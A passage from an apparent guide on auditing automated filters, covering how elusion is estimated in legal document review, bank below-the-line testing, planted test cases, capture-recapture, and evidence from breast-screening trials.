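Courts have some of the most detailed procedures for sampling an ignored set. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over its *responsive* documents, meaning those that the other side's requests cover. Collections can run to millions of pages, so many parties use *technology-assisted review*, in which software predicts which documents are responsive and people never read the others. Lawyers use the term *elusion* for the false omission rate, which here is the share of those unread documents that are responsive.

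Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced legal practitioners used keywords to search a document collection they knew well. The practitioners believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they found about 20%.

An order from a price-fixing case in Illinois, by Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, lays out a complete procedure. Once a party believes it has found substantially all its responsive documents, it has to do the following:

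1. Divide the collection into a *responsive pile*, a *rejected pile* of documents that a person read and marked as not responsive, and an *unread pile* that the software excluded from human review.
2. Draw 500 documents at random from the responsive pile, 500 from the rejected pile and 2,000 from the unread pile.
3. Mix the 3,000 documents and remove any sign of which pile they came from or how anyone marked them before. A lawyer who knows the case then marks each one as responsive or not.
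4. Give the other side a table with the pile and new marking of every sampled document, the recall estimate, and a copy of every responsive document that the review had missed, unless it is legally privileged.
5. Discuss with the other side whether the review is substantially complete. If the rejected or unread pile still holds a substantial number of responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues the review and repeats the validation as needed. A *special master*, an expert whom the court has appointed, settles disputes.

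The recall formula scales each sample up to its pile:

- found = size of responsive pile × responsive documents in its sample / 500
- wrongly rejected = size of rejected pile × responsive documents in its sample / 500
- never read = size of unread pile × responsive documents in its sample / 2,000
- recall = found / (found + wrongly rejected + never read)

Here is an invented example with a million documents.

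| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Rejected | 140,000 | 500 | 15 | 4,200 |
| Unread | 800,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,000 |

The estimated recall is 54,000 / 66,200, or 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 86%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 responsive documents in the unread sample. Each represents 400 documents in the pile, and a count of 20 is compatible with a long-run average of about 12 to 31.

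Under the order, a recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the figure "shall not be dispositive". A review can fail with a higher recall or pass with a lower one, depending on what it missed. The 8,000 documents represented by the 20 in the example hardly matter if those 20 are copies of a newsletter, but if one is an email in which two companies agree on a price, the other side will reasonably want the search to continue. The same principle is useful in any audit, because a miss rate doesn't measure how important the misses were.

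The procedure works because responsive documents are fairly common, at 6.6% of the collection in the example. In the running example, an auditor who sampled 2,000 ignored cases would expect to find only one miss. Ahmadia and colleagues give an intermediate example, a collection of 500,000 documents of which 2% are responsive. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains ten responsive ones, so the estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 2% as exact when it also comes from a sample.

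Some courts fix the precision instead of the sample size. *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020) uses nearly the same blind procedure but requires a sample of non-responsive documents large enough to estimate recall to within three percentage points, up to 2,500 documents. In the invented example, that precision would take about 7,600 documents, so the sample would be limited to 2,500 and the margin of error would be about five points.

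Both orders assume that the collection is complete. But parties often apply keywords first, and documents the keywords exclude never enter the piles. A measured recall of 82% is then 82% of the relevant documents that survived the keyword filter. The same problem arises whenever one filter feeds another, so supervisors who want the recall of the whole chain have to sample what every stage discards.

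### AI review in the courts in 2025 and 2026

American courts now treat generative AI much like the older software, and they differ on how much of the validation the other side may see. Ahmadia and colleagues list rulings on validation from 2012 onwards. In 2024 a California court required disclosure of recall and prevalence in Uber's passenger-assault litigation but set no minimum for either. In April 2025 a New Jersey court described a validation protocol in a case about insulin prices.

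The closest test so far is *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which LinkedIn planned to let a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, make the final decisions about which documents were responsive. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three of the plaintiffs' demands about the tool in an order signed on June 30, 2026. She treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review under the parties' existing protocol, but her order doesn't bind other courts.

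The plaintiffs had asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the AI's predictions. Beeler called this "discovery on discovery". New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) explains that a party can get such discovery only by showing a "specific deficiency" rather than speculating. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) adds that LinkedIn's disclosures had already satisfied the protocol.

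The requirement is hard to meet when the deficiency is missed documents, because the plaintiffs would normally need an elusion sample to discover it. They might get lucky, for instance if another company produces its copy of an email that LinkedIn should have produced too, but they can seldom point to anything specific in documents that nobody has read. The court's concern is still reasonable, since lawsuits would become much more expensive if every party could litigate the other's search methods.

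The plaintiffs in the chicken case were entitled to the numbers because the order provided for them before the review was finished. Anyone who buys a filter from a vendor should similarly put the audit and access to its results into the contract. Law firms advise clients to do the sampling even when they may not have to disclose it. DLA Piper (2026) describes elusion, precision and recall as important parts of a defensible AI review.

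### Auditing some cases more often than others

A random sample doesn't have to give every case the same probability of selection, as long as somebody records the probabilities. Auditors may want to read more of the cases near the threshold, and the recorded probabilities let them correct for the distortion this causes.

The correction is called *inverse-probability weighting*. If a case had a one-in-20 chance of being audited, it stands for 20 cases like it, so it counts 20 times. Escalated cases count once, because people read all of them. With *q* as the probability that a person reads a given case, the formula is:

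estimated miss rate = sum of 1/q over the misses found / sum of 1/q over all important cases found, whether ignored or escalated

Suppose supervisors in the running example audit a quarter of the 8,000 ignored cases nearest the threshold and one in 20 of the other 72,000.

| Group | Cases | Read by a person | Weight (1/q) | Important cases found | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 360 | 360 |
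| Ignored, near the threshold | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Ignored, all others | 72,000 | 3,600 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The estimated miss rate is 40/400, or 10%. Without the weights, a supervisor could underestimate or overestimate the rate. Dividing the six misses by the 366 important cases that people saw gives 1.6%. Treating the 5,600 audited cases as an ordinary random sample gives 86 misses in the ignored set and a miss rate of 19%.

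The weights can make the estimate depend heavily on a single case, which in this example accounts for half the estimated misses. If the sample had left that case out, the estimate would have been 5%, and if it had included another like it, 14%. Oversampling the cases near the threshold gives a good estimate for those cases but doesn't improve the estimate for the rest.

Pinterest estimates how much its content filter misses by auditing a random sample of the items that the filter passes. *PinSieve* describes a model that checks the image and text of borderline items, which simpler software couldn't decide about, for one kind of low-quality content. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically, and people review the rest. The system logs each item's probability of being audited and whether its label came from ordinary review or an audit.

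Pinterest ran the model alongside the previous one for three weeks before switching over. The share of borderline items that passed automatically rose from 20.48% to 41.99%, and the estimated miss rate was 13.18%, slightly lower than before. This is an improvement, though about one in eight low-quality borderline items still gets through. The estimate doesn't cover items that the simpler software had already let through. It also comes without a confidence interval or the number of audited misses behind it, so it is hard to say whether even the first decimal place is meaningful.

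Pinterest also clips extreme weights, capping them at a maximum so that a single rare case can't dominate the result. This makes the estimate steadier but usually biases it. In the worked example, a cap of 10 would halve the contribution of the miss far from the threshold and reduce the estimated miss rate from 10% to 7.7%. Clipping reduces the weight of the misses auditors are least likely to find, so a supervisor should ask for the result with and without it.

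Weighting cannot correct for an audit probability of zero. If the sampling software skips some type of case, such as items in a language that no reviewer reads, the estimate covers only the remaining cases, with no sign that any were left out.

Labels from random audits are also useful for retraining, because the errors people happen to see are a distorted sample of all the errors. When the Pinterest team retrained its model on cases the model had got wrong, the miss rate on the next month's data was 72% with half the items passing automatically. Retraining on a representative random selection gave a miss rate of 16%.

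### When reviewers overlook the misses

These calculations assume that reviewers will recognise a miss when they open it. The clearest evidence that they may not comes from cervical screening. In *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001) used a 25,124-slide clinical trial of an automated screening device to measure how well people reread negative smears. Counting even the mildest category of abnormality, the rereaders missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. The rereaders found 11 cases, while the device found 80 and missed 34%.

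Rereaders probably do worse because the first screening has already caught the easy abnormalities. The remaining ones are rarer and are faint or ambiguous. Renshaw and colleagues conclude that laboratories can't use routine rereading to calculate the first screening's miss rate.

Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, write that most US laboratories report finding well over 95% of abnormal smears, but the figure in large blinded studies is around 80%. When a laboratory estimates its recall by rereading negative smears, the rereaders' own misses can explain much of the gap. Of 1,000 abnormal smears, a laboratory with a true recall of 80% finds 800. If it reread all its negative smears and caught 27% of the 200 misses, it would find 54 more. Counting only those 54 as misses, it would calculate a recall of 800/854, or 94%.

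The rule of three needs the same adjustment. If reviewers recognise a share *s* of the misses they see, a clean sample of n cases only shows that the false omission rate is below 3/(n × s). If *s* is 27%, as in the smear trial, the rate could be as high as 0.56% after a clean sample of 2,000, or about 440 misses. The lowest plausible recall would then be 45% instead of 75%.

To use this formula, supervisors have to estimate s. A laboratory in Montreal did this by reversing the order of the two readings. A colleague first looked at each smear for 45 to 90 seconds and recorded whether it seemed abnormal. The full screener then examined it without knowing the colleague's answer. Since the full screening found many abnormal smears, the laboratory could calculate what share of them the quick look had caught. If the quick look catches half, for every miss it reveals there is probably another that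 neither person saw, so the laboratory doubles the measured miss rate.

Renshaw and colleagues applied this to 51,792 smears and estimated the laboratory's recall at 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual screeners' recall ranged from 64% to 100%. These figures are probably still somewhat too high, because the correction assumes that a smear one person missed is no harder than average for the other to catch.

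In a filter audit, supervisors can mix escalated cases that are known to matter into the sample and count how many the reviewers recognise. *Technological advances*, a review of Wales's screening programme, reports that at least two Welsh laboratories did something similar by adding known abnormal slides to the negative ones that staff were rechecking. Wales also rechecked every negative smear for about 60 seconds instead of rereading 10% at normal speed, because research had found the quick check just as good at preventing misses.

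The Broiler Chicken formula partly protects against this problem because the same expert marks the samples from all the piles. If the expert overlooks a fifth of the responsive documents in each sample, every estimate falls by a fifth and the calculated recall stays the same. This protection fails if the documents that the first review missed are harder to recognise than the others, which is likely.

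False alarms by the reviewer can distort the estimate more. In the invented example, an expert who wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as responsive would mark about 20 in the sample of unread documents, even if none of them were responsive. The formula would scale those mistakes up to an estimate of 8,000 missed documents. The rarer true misses are, the more an audit's result depends on false alarms, so a second reviewer should confirm each apparent miss before it is counted.

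### Keeping the reviewer blind

Reviewers who know what the system decided tend to agree with it, as radiologists did with the wrongly labelled X-rays. Hiding the label isn't enough if the audit sample contains only ignored cases, because the reviewer then knows that the system classified all of them as routine. The court order therefore requires the sample to include documents from the responsive pile. The mixture also keeps reviewers attentive, because they find responsive documents more often. In the invented example, 16% of the 3,000 documents are responsive, compared with 1% of the unread ones.

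In a Polish audit of cervical smears, experts were to reassess 613 slides that laboratories had called negative before the women were found to have invasive cancer. An expert who knew this might see cancer where there was none. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* explains that the organisers therefore selected another 1,226 slides at random to blind the experts.

Whoever does the original sorting should be blind too. CMS tells laboratories that screeners shouldn't know which slides will be reread, since they could take more care with those. When software does the sorting, the people who run it might have a similar motive. A vendor that can tell which cases will be audited could send them to a slower and better model.

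Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers make a second pass after the blind one, in which they see the original decision wherever it differs from theirs and may change their minds. The reviewers log every change. This does catch careless mistakes, which matter a great deal when misses are rare. But it also exposes the reviewers to the very influence that the blinding removed, and the changes will tend to favour the system. A safer version is to give the disputed cases to another person, again without saying who decided what. (Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, which makes the tool that LinkedIn used.)

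Blinding doesn't remove a conflict of interest. In the chicken case, the expert could be a lawyer for the party whose search was being tested, and that party would prefer to find few misses. The other side receives the documents the expert marked as responsive but not those marked as irrelevant, so it can't easily check whether the expert wrongly rejected any. An organisation auditing its own filter can reduce the problem by having people outside the team that runs it reread some of the negative verdicts.

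### Samples that aren't random

Auditors often read a *convenience sample*, meaning whichever cases are easiest to get at, such as the first 500 in the list, last Friday's or the ones somebody complained about. The rule of three doesn't apply to these samples, however large, because nobody knows how likely a miss was to be included. If the filter failed overnight, an auditor could read 10,000 cases from the day shift and find no misses.

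The error can also make a system look worse than it is. CDC, the US public health agency, warns readers to check how a laboratory calculated its reported miss rate. In some studies, researchers reread smears from women at high risk or women who later received a diagnosis, and misses are more common in these smears than in negative smears overall. The US rule requires laboratories to include cases from higher-risk patients in their 10%. A laboratory that deliberately draws more of these cases has to weight its results to account for each case's chance of being audited before it can calculate a rate for all its negative cases.

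Reusing a sample causes a similar problem. If developers study the misses in an audit sample and adjust the filter until it catches them, the filter will do well on that sample even if it hasn't improved on other cases, so they need to draw a new sample to test it.

A random draw can turn into a convenience sample when some of the selected cases are unavailable. In the Polish audit, laboratories refused to provide some of the slides or could not, and after further exclusions the analysis covered 374 of the 613 suspected misses, or 61%. The researchers compared these with the rest and found a significant difference in only one recorded characteristic. That is reassuring, but the comparison can't show whether laboratories were more reluctant to hand over their most embarrassing slides.

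When misses are rare, a few unreadable cases can matter more than all the cases the auditors read. Suppose 20 of 2,000 sampled cases won't open and the other 1,980 are routine. If all 20 were misses, the false omission rate would be 1%, or 800 misses a month. That is unlikely, but the filter may also have failed to read files that people can't open. Auditors should report such cases separately and try to recover them, rather than replace them with the next cases on the list.

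## Finding rare and serious misses

Random sampling can measure how often a filter is wrong, but it seldom finds the most serious misses, because these are usually a small part of the total. Suppose that 2 of the 40 misses a month in the running example are serious enough to cost a life or bankrupt a company. A random sample of 2,000 ignored cases has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them, so a monthly audit of that size would find one about every 20 months. To have a 95% chance of finding one in a given month, people would have to read about 62,000 of the 80,000 ignored cases. At a minute each, that would take more than 1,000 of the 1,300 hours the filter saves.

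Supervisors can look for rare and serious misses by reading the cases that the filter only just ignored, inserting important cases of their own, running a second detector over the ignored set, or waiting for the consequences. These methods can reveal misses that a random sample would probably not contain, but they also mislead in ways that a random sample doesn't.

### Looking just below the threshold

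Banks have a routine for checking the cases just below a threshold, where misses are usually most common. They are legally required to report suspicious transactions, and their software raises an alert when a customer's activity crosses a threshold, such as the total cash deposited in a week. Investigators review the alerts and decide which to report. Transactions below the thresholds are the bank's ignored set.

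Banks call the routine *below-the-line testing*. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, lists it among the methods that local banks commonly use to set thresholds. CBUAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, suggests that institutions with larger transaction volumes consider it. A test can work like this:

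1. The bank reruns past transactions through a test copy of the system with a lower threshold.
2. It draws a sample of the alerts that appear only at the lower setting.
3. Investigators work through the sample as if these were ordinary alerts.
4. The bank compares the share that they would report with the share among alerts just above the threshold.

If the two shares are similar, the threshold is screening out transactions about as suspicious as the ones it lets through, and the bank should lower it.

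Above-the-line testing instead raises the threshold to see which alerts the bank could do without. CBUAE presents the two tests partly as a way to reduce false alarms. Management has reason to prefer above-the-line testing because it tends to reduce the work, whereas below-the-line testing tends to add to it.

U.S. Bank gave in to this incentive by limiting the number of alerts its software could raise each month, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a decision by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. From 2007, the bank's staff tested samples of the alerts that fell just below the resulting cut-off. In November 2011, they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests had led to a suspicious activity report.

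Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. But the bank had only about 30 investigators, and the limits let it avoid hiring more, so in April 2012 it stopped the tests. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they showed it was failing to address an ongoing problem. When the bank later re-examined its transactions, mostly for six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity that the suppressed alerts would have covered. FinCEN set the bank's penalty at $185 million and later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

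The testing had worked well, but the bank had not set a rule beforehand for which result would force it to lower the threshold. The decision to stop testing should also need approval from someone whose budget doesn't benefit from stopping.

American banks now have less official guidance on such tests. In April 2026, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, replaced the existing guidance on statistical models and withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The earlier advice included periodic tests of thresholds, according to Mondaq's summary. The new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, and supervisors won't criticise banks for departing from it. Banks still have a legal duty to monitor, and U.S. Bank was penalised for breaking the law and regulations rather than for ignoring guidance. A New York rule, reproduced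 by Justia, also requires testing before and after a monitoring programme goes live.

The 50% figure from U.S. Bank shows that the cut-off was badly placed, but it doesn't measure the share of all unexamined transactions that were suspicious, because the staff chose to check those most likely to be suspicious. In the weighted audit described earlier, applying the miss rate near the threshold to all 80,000 ignored cases would give 200 misses a month, five times the true number of 40. Assuming there were no misses further down would give 20, half the true number.

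A clean result just below the threshold also provides no evidence about cases the filter scored far below it or never scored at all. U.S. Bank had a rule that blocked new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three scenarios found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. According to the US Department of Justice, TD Bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Testing just below the threshold would have found none of those transactions because they were never scored.

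HKMA describes one bank whose system is closer to the filters discussed here. A machine-learning model gives every alert an additional risk score, and the system dismisses low-risk alerts without an investigator's review. Staff check samples of the dismissed alerts, and the bank tracks the false omission rate, which is the percentage of dismissed alerts that the system dismissed wrongly.

### Planting cases with known answers

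A *planted case* is a case with a known answer that supervisors insert among real ones to see whether the system catches it. Airports do this with threat image projection, or TIP. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's belongings to test whether the screener, the security officer at the screen, spots it. Many countries require TIP, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of the planted images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

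Real bombs are so rare that without threat image projection (TIP), which plants images of threats in X-ray scans, an airport would have almost no data on whether its screeners can find them. TIP also gives screeners regular feedback and makes threats appear more often, which should help because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

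Threat image projection (TIP) tests people, so to test a filter, supervisors have to insert the test case before the software scores it, ideally at the point where real cases enter. Inserting it there tests the whole chain and can also reveal faults like the session timeout that kept thousands of Scottish mammograms from reaching the AI.

Suppose supervisors insert 50 important cases in this way and the filter escalates 47 of them. The measured miss rate is 3/50, or 6%, and the 95% confidence interval for cases like these is 1.3% to 16.5%. If the planted cases are typical of the 400 important cases a month in the running example, the filter misses between 5 and 66 of those 400 each month.

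This rules out a filter that misses a fifth of such cases, but it can't distinguish one that meets the earlier 5% limit from the one in the running example, which misses 10%. A filter that misses 10% would still catch at least 47 of 50 about a quarter of the time. If supervisors planted 500 cases and the filter caught the same share, the range for its miss rate would narrow to about 4% to 8.5%.

Even so, planted cases are an efficient way to test a miss rate, because every one is a case that the filter should escalate. If the filter catches all of about 60 planted cases, that is enough to show that its miss rate for such cases is below 5%. Showing the same thing with a random sample took 12,000 clean cases, because nearly all of them were routine. But planted cases can't measure the false omission rate, which also depends on how many important cases there are.

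The total of 47 out of 50 can hide a pattern in the misses. If the 50 cases included ten of each of five kinds, and all three misses were of the same kind, the filter caught only 7 out of 10 of that kind. The true share it catches of that kind could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. A supervisor should look at the three misses before quoting the 94%. Fifty slightly altered copies of five originals would also be much weaker evidence than 50 separate cases.

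All these calculations depend on planted cases resembling real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested this for TIP by having 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images from the screeners' own airport. After correction for how the images had been chosen, the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the object was in an impossible position, such as passing through another item. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images with threats among loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with threats in a bag.

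Unrealistic images should generally be easier to catch, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the TIP score probably overestimates how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on planted images also do well in a certification test. Real threats might be harder to detect than even the realistic images, but the study included no real threats for comparison. The screeners who judged the images had also rarely seen a real bomb on an X-ray.

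If 17 of the 50 planted cases in the example, or 34%, were so artificial that any filter would catch them, only the other 33 would be informative. With three misses among those 33, the measured miss rate would be 9% instead of 6%, and the true rate could be as high as 24%.

Learned filters may be even easier to fool in this way than people. Carbon Filter, for example, keeps an alert in the queue when its command line is rare enough, so it could catch a clumsily made test attack just because the attack is odd. A real attacker would try to look ordinary. Planted cases also tend to be easy because they usually come from an archive of cases that somebody recognised, which leaves out those everyone overlooked. The best cases to plant are probably old misses that were discovered later, provided the developers haven't used them to train the filter.

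Airports can get more realistic images by combining the threat and the bag in advance and checking the result. This only works where screeners can't see the real bag and notice that it doesn't match the image. Documents and alerts seldom have this restriction. Riz à Porta and colleagues also advise planting some threats in trays, even though they look less realistic there, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays. Supervisors should similarly plant cases in every source that feeds a filter.

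The supervisors need a confidential list of the planted cases so they can stop a planted scan from starting real treatment and leave it out of the monthly figures. The people who tune the filter shouldn't see the list, because they may tune the filter to those cases.

### Running a second detector

A second system can also search the ignored set for misses. Suppose it flags 800 of the 80,000 ignored cases in the running example, and 20 of the 40 misses are among them. People who read those 800 would find one miss per 40 cases instead of one per 2,000.

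Breast screening programmes have used AI in this role, with human readers doing the original sorting. In the Scottish study described earlier, De Vries and colleagues had two or three senior readers look again at a woman's images if the human readers had decided not to recall her but the AI would have. The areas the AI found suspicious were marked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Exams with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this worked better than double reading alone.

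Two detectors can also provide an estimate of what both of them missed. The method is called *capture-recapture*, after the way ecologists count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose there are N cancers in total, an unknown number. Detector A finds a of them, detector B finds b, and m appear on both lists. If B's chance of finding a cancer doesn't depend on whether A found it, then B's cancers are a fair sample of all the cancers. A should therefore have found about the same share of B's cancers as of the total:

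m / b = a / N, so N = a × b / m

In the Spanish AITIC trial, the same women's mammograms were read with and without AI. Standard reading found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228, with 174 found by both.

N = 198 × 228 / 174 ≈ 259

Together the two strategies found 252 cancers and missed an estimated seven or so. The same number comes from multiplying the 24 cancers that only standard reading found by the 54 that only the AI strategy found, then dividing by the 174 that both found (24 × 54 / 174 = 7.4). Chance could move the estimate by six or seven either way. If the estimate is right, standard reading found 76% of the cancers, the AI strategy 88%, and the two together 97%.

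The 97% is almost certainly too high, because the two strategies didn't fail independently. Both relied on radiologists reading the same images, and a tumour that dense tissue hides from one reader is probably hidden from the next. To see how much this can matter, suppose there are 300 cancers. Each of two detectors finds 90% of the 200 clear ones and 20% of the 100 faint ones, and within each group they fail independently.

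| | Cancers | Found by each detector | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 200 | 180 | 162 | 2 |
| Faint | 100 | 20 | 4 | 64 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 166 | 66 |

The formula gives 200 × 200 / 166, or 241 cancers. The detectors found 234 between them, which leaves an estimated seven that both missed, as in AITIC. The actual number was 66. The estimate is too low because both lists consist mostly of clear cancers, so they overlap heavily, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many cancers remain.

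The blind spots that people and AI share are large in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI flagged 54% of all cancers that doctors eventually diagnosed, but only 25% of *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. If the AI's failures had been unrelated to those of the human readers, the two percentages should have been about the same. Part of the gap exists because some interval cancers hadn't yet grown when the woman was screened. Transpara, the software used in AITIC, does better and recognises about half of interval cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

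A figure in the same paper allows a rough check on the AITIC estimate. In the German screening programme, where two people read every mammogram, screening found only about 70% to 72% of cancers, and the rest surfaced later. If standard reading in Córdoba was no better, the 198 cancers it found would imply a total of about 276 to 283, and both strategies would have missed 24 to 31 instead of seven. The comparison is loose, because the populations differ and the German figure counts some cancers that no one could have seen at the time, but it still suggests that seven is at the low end of the range.

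For a filter, supervisors need to run the second detector on the escalated cases as well as the ignored ones. Suppose that in the running example it flags 20 of the filter's misses and 320 of the 360 important cases that were escalated, or 89%. If supervisors assume that the detector's errors are independent of the filter's, they will take the 20 to be 89% of the misses and estimate a total of about 22 or 23. The actual total is 40, and the estimate is too low because the filter's misses are harder for the detector to catch than the escalated cases. The estimate is still useful as a rough minimum, and a high estimate is a reason to act.

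The estimate can also be too high if a developer built the second detector to look for what the first one overlooks, because the lists then overlap less than they would by chance. The same happens when the two systems record the same case under different numbers and nobody matches them.

The second detector should ideally use different information. Another model trained on the same images and labels will probably make many of the same mistakes, whereas a forensic scan of a computer can find an infection that never produced an unusual alert. HKMA's review used a partly independent check. It rebuilt the banks' detection rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those of the live systems. This can expose a wrong setting or a misrouted transaction code, but if the specification leaves out a kind of laundering, the rebuilt system will miss it too.

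### Waiting for outcomes

Some misses come to light when they cause harm. An organisation that kept a record of each ignored case can then search for similar ones. Of the four methods, only this one can find a kind of miss that neither the supervisors nor a second detector would have recognised.

The best example is MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial mentioned earlier. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports on the trial. Researchers randomly assigned women to either standard reading by two radiologists or a system in which AI sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted the interval cancers.

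| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The analysis covered 105,915 women. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore doesn't establish the 12% reduction reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The investigators set out to show that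 AI didn't make the rate more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that test.

That margin allows a larger rise in misses than it seems to, because most interval cancers aren't misses. Some had not yet developed at screening. ecancer cites estimates that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of them on the earlier mammogram, which would be about 19 to 28 of the 93 in the group with standard reading. If the AI had doubled these visible misses and changed nothing else, total interval cancers would have risen by only 20% to 30%. The upper limit of 18% rules this out, but a 60% to 90% increase in visible misses would still fit the data. When an outcome includes cancers that no reader could have spotted, a trial must be very large to detect even a big change in misses.

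The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it mostly reflects additional detections rather than a matching drop in misses that later caused symptoms. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers seem to be ones that wouldn't have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may still help the women, and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

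The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and its full results came out at the end of January 2026. A hospital that wanted to know whether the system was safe before relying on it would have waited nearly five years, and vendors may well have updated their software in the meantime. The result applies to the version used in the trial, and it comes from a single country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

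At least one radiologist read every exam in MASAI, so the trial had no ignored set and supports replacing only the second reader of low-risk exams. AITIC did clear exams without a reader, but it compared cancers found at screening, not interval cancers. Together, the two results don't show that clearing exams without a reader leaves the interval cancer rate unchanged. Testing that would take a trial that clears exams as AITIC did and follows the women for interval cancers as MASAI did.

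Outside a trial, supervisors usually have no comparison group. If 50 patients the filter ignored return with a serious illness in a year, that number alone doesn't show whether the filter did worse than people would have. The organisation may also never hear about some misses. A patient may go to another hospital, and someone who receives a "normal" result may wait longer before seeking help, which delays the evidence of the mistake. A relevant document that a law firm's software ignored may never be found. The number of reported misses is therefore a minimum, and a year with few reports is weak evidence that there were few misses.

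### Comparing the four methods

The numbers of cases in the table come from the examples above, so a real system could differ a lot from them.

| Method | Main cost | Delay | Misses it reveals | Misses it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing below the threshold | About 400 cases read per miss found | Days to weeks | Borderline cases and a badly placed threshold | Cases with very low scores or none |
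| Planted cases | Making realistic cases, then very little reading | Days | Failures on known kinds of case, and faults in how cases reach the filter | Kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| Second detector | Buying or building it, plus about 40 cases read per miss found | Days to weeks | Cases that one system handles badly and the other handles well | Cases that are hard for both |
| Later outcomes | Linking records and following people up | Months to years | Misses that do noticeable harm, including unexpected kinds | Misses whose effects never get back to the organisation |

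Planted cases are probably the best place to start when supervisors can describe the miss they fear, since a few dozen can expose a serious weakness within days. They are of little use against dangers nobody has thought of. A second detector with access to different information can find those sooner than checking outcomes can, though outcomes are more independent evidence. Testing below the threshold mainly helps supervisors decide where to set it. It is a poor choice for a team with time for only one kind of check, because it covers only cases where the filter was already uncertain.

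When a complaint or a second detector reveals a miss, supervisors can turn it into planted cases, with several realistic variations, and run them again after every update. They should report the results separately from the random audit, because adding these misses to the random sample's total would make the estimated miss rate rise whenever they searched harder, even if the filter hadn't changed.

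## Alerts and responses when ignoring stops being sound

A parallel run tests a filter on the cases that arrive during the run. A filter that passes can later become unsafe through a fault, an update or *drift*, which is a change in the inputs or in what they mean. Supervisors therefore need signals that would reveal this and a plan for responding when a signal changes.

### What can change after approval

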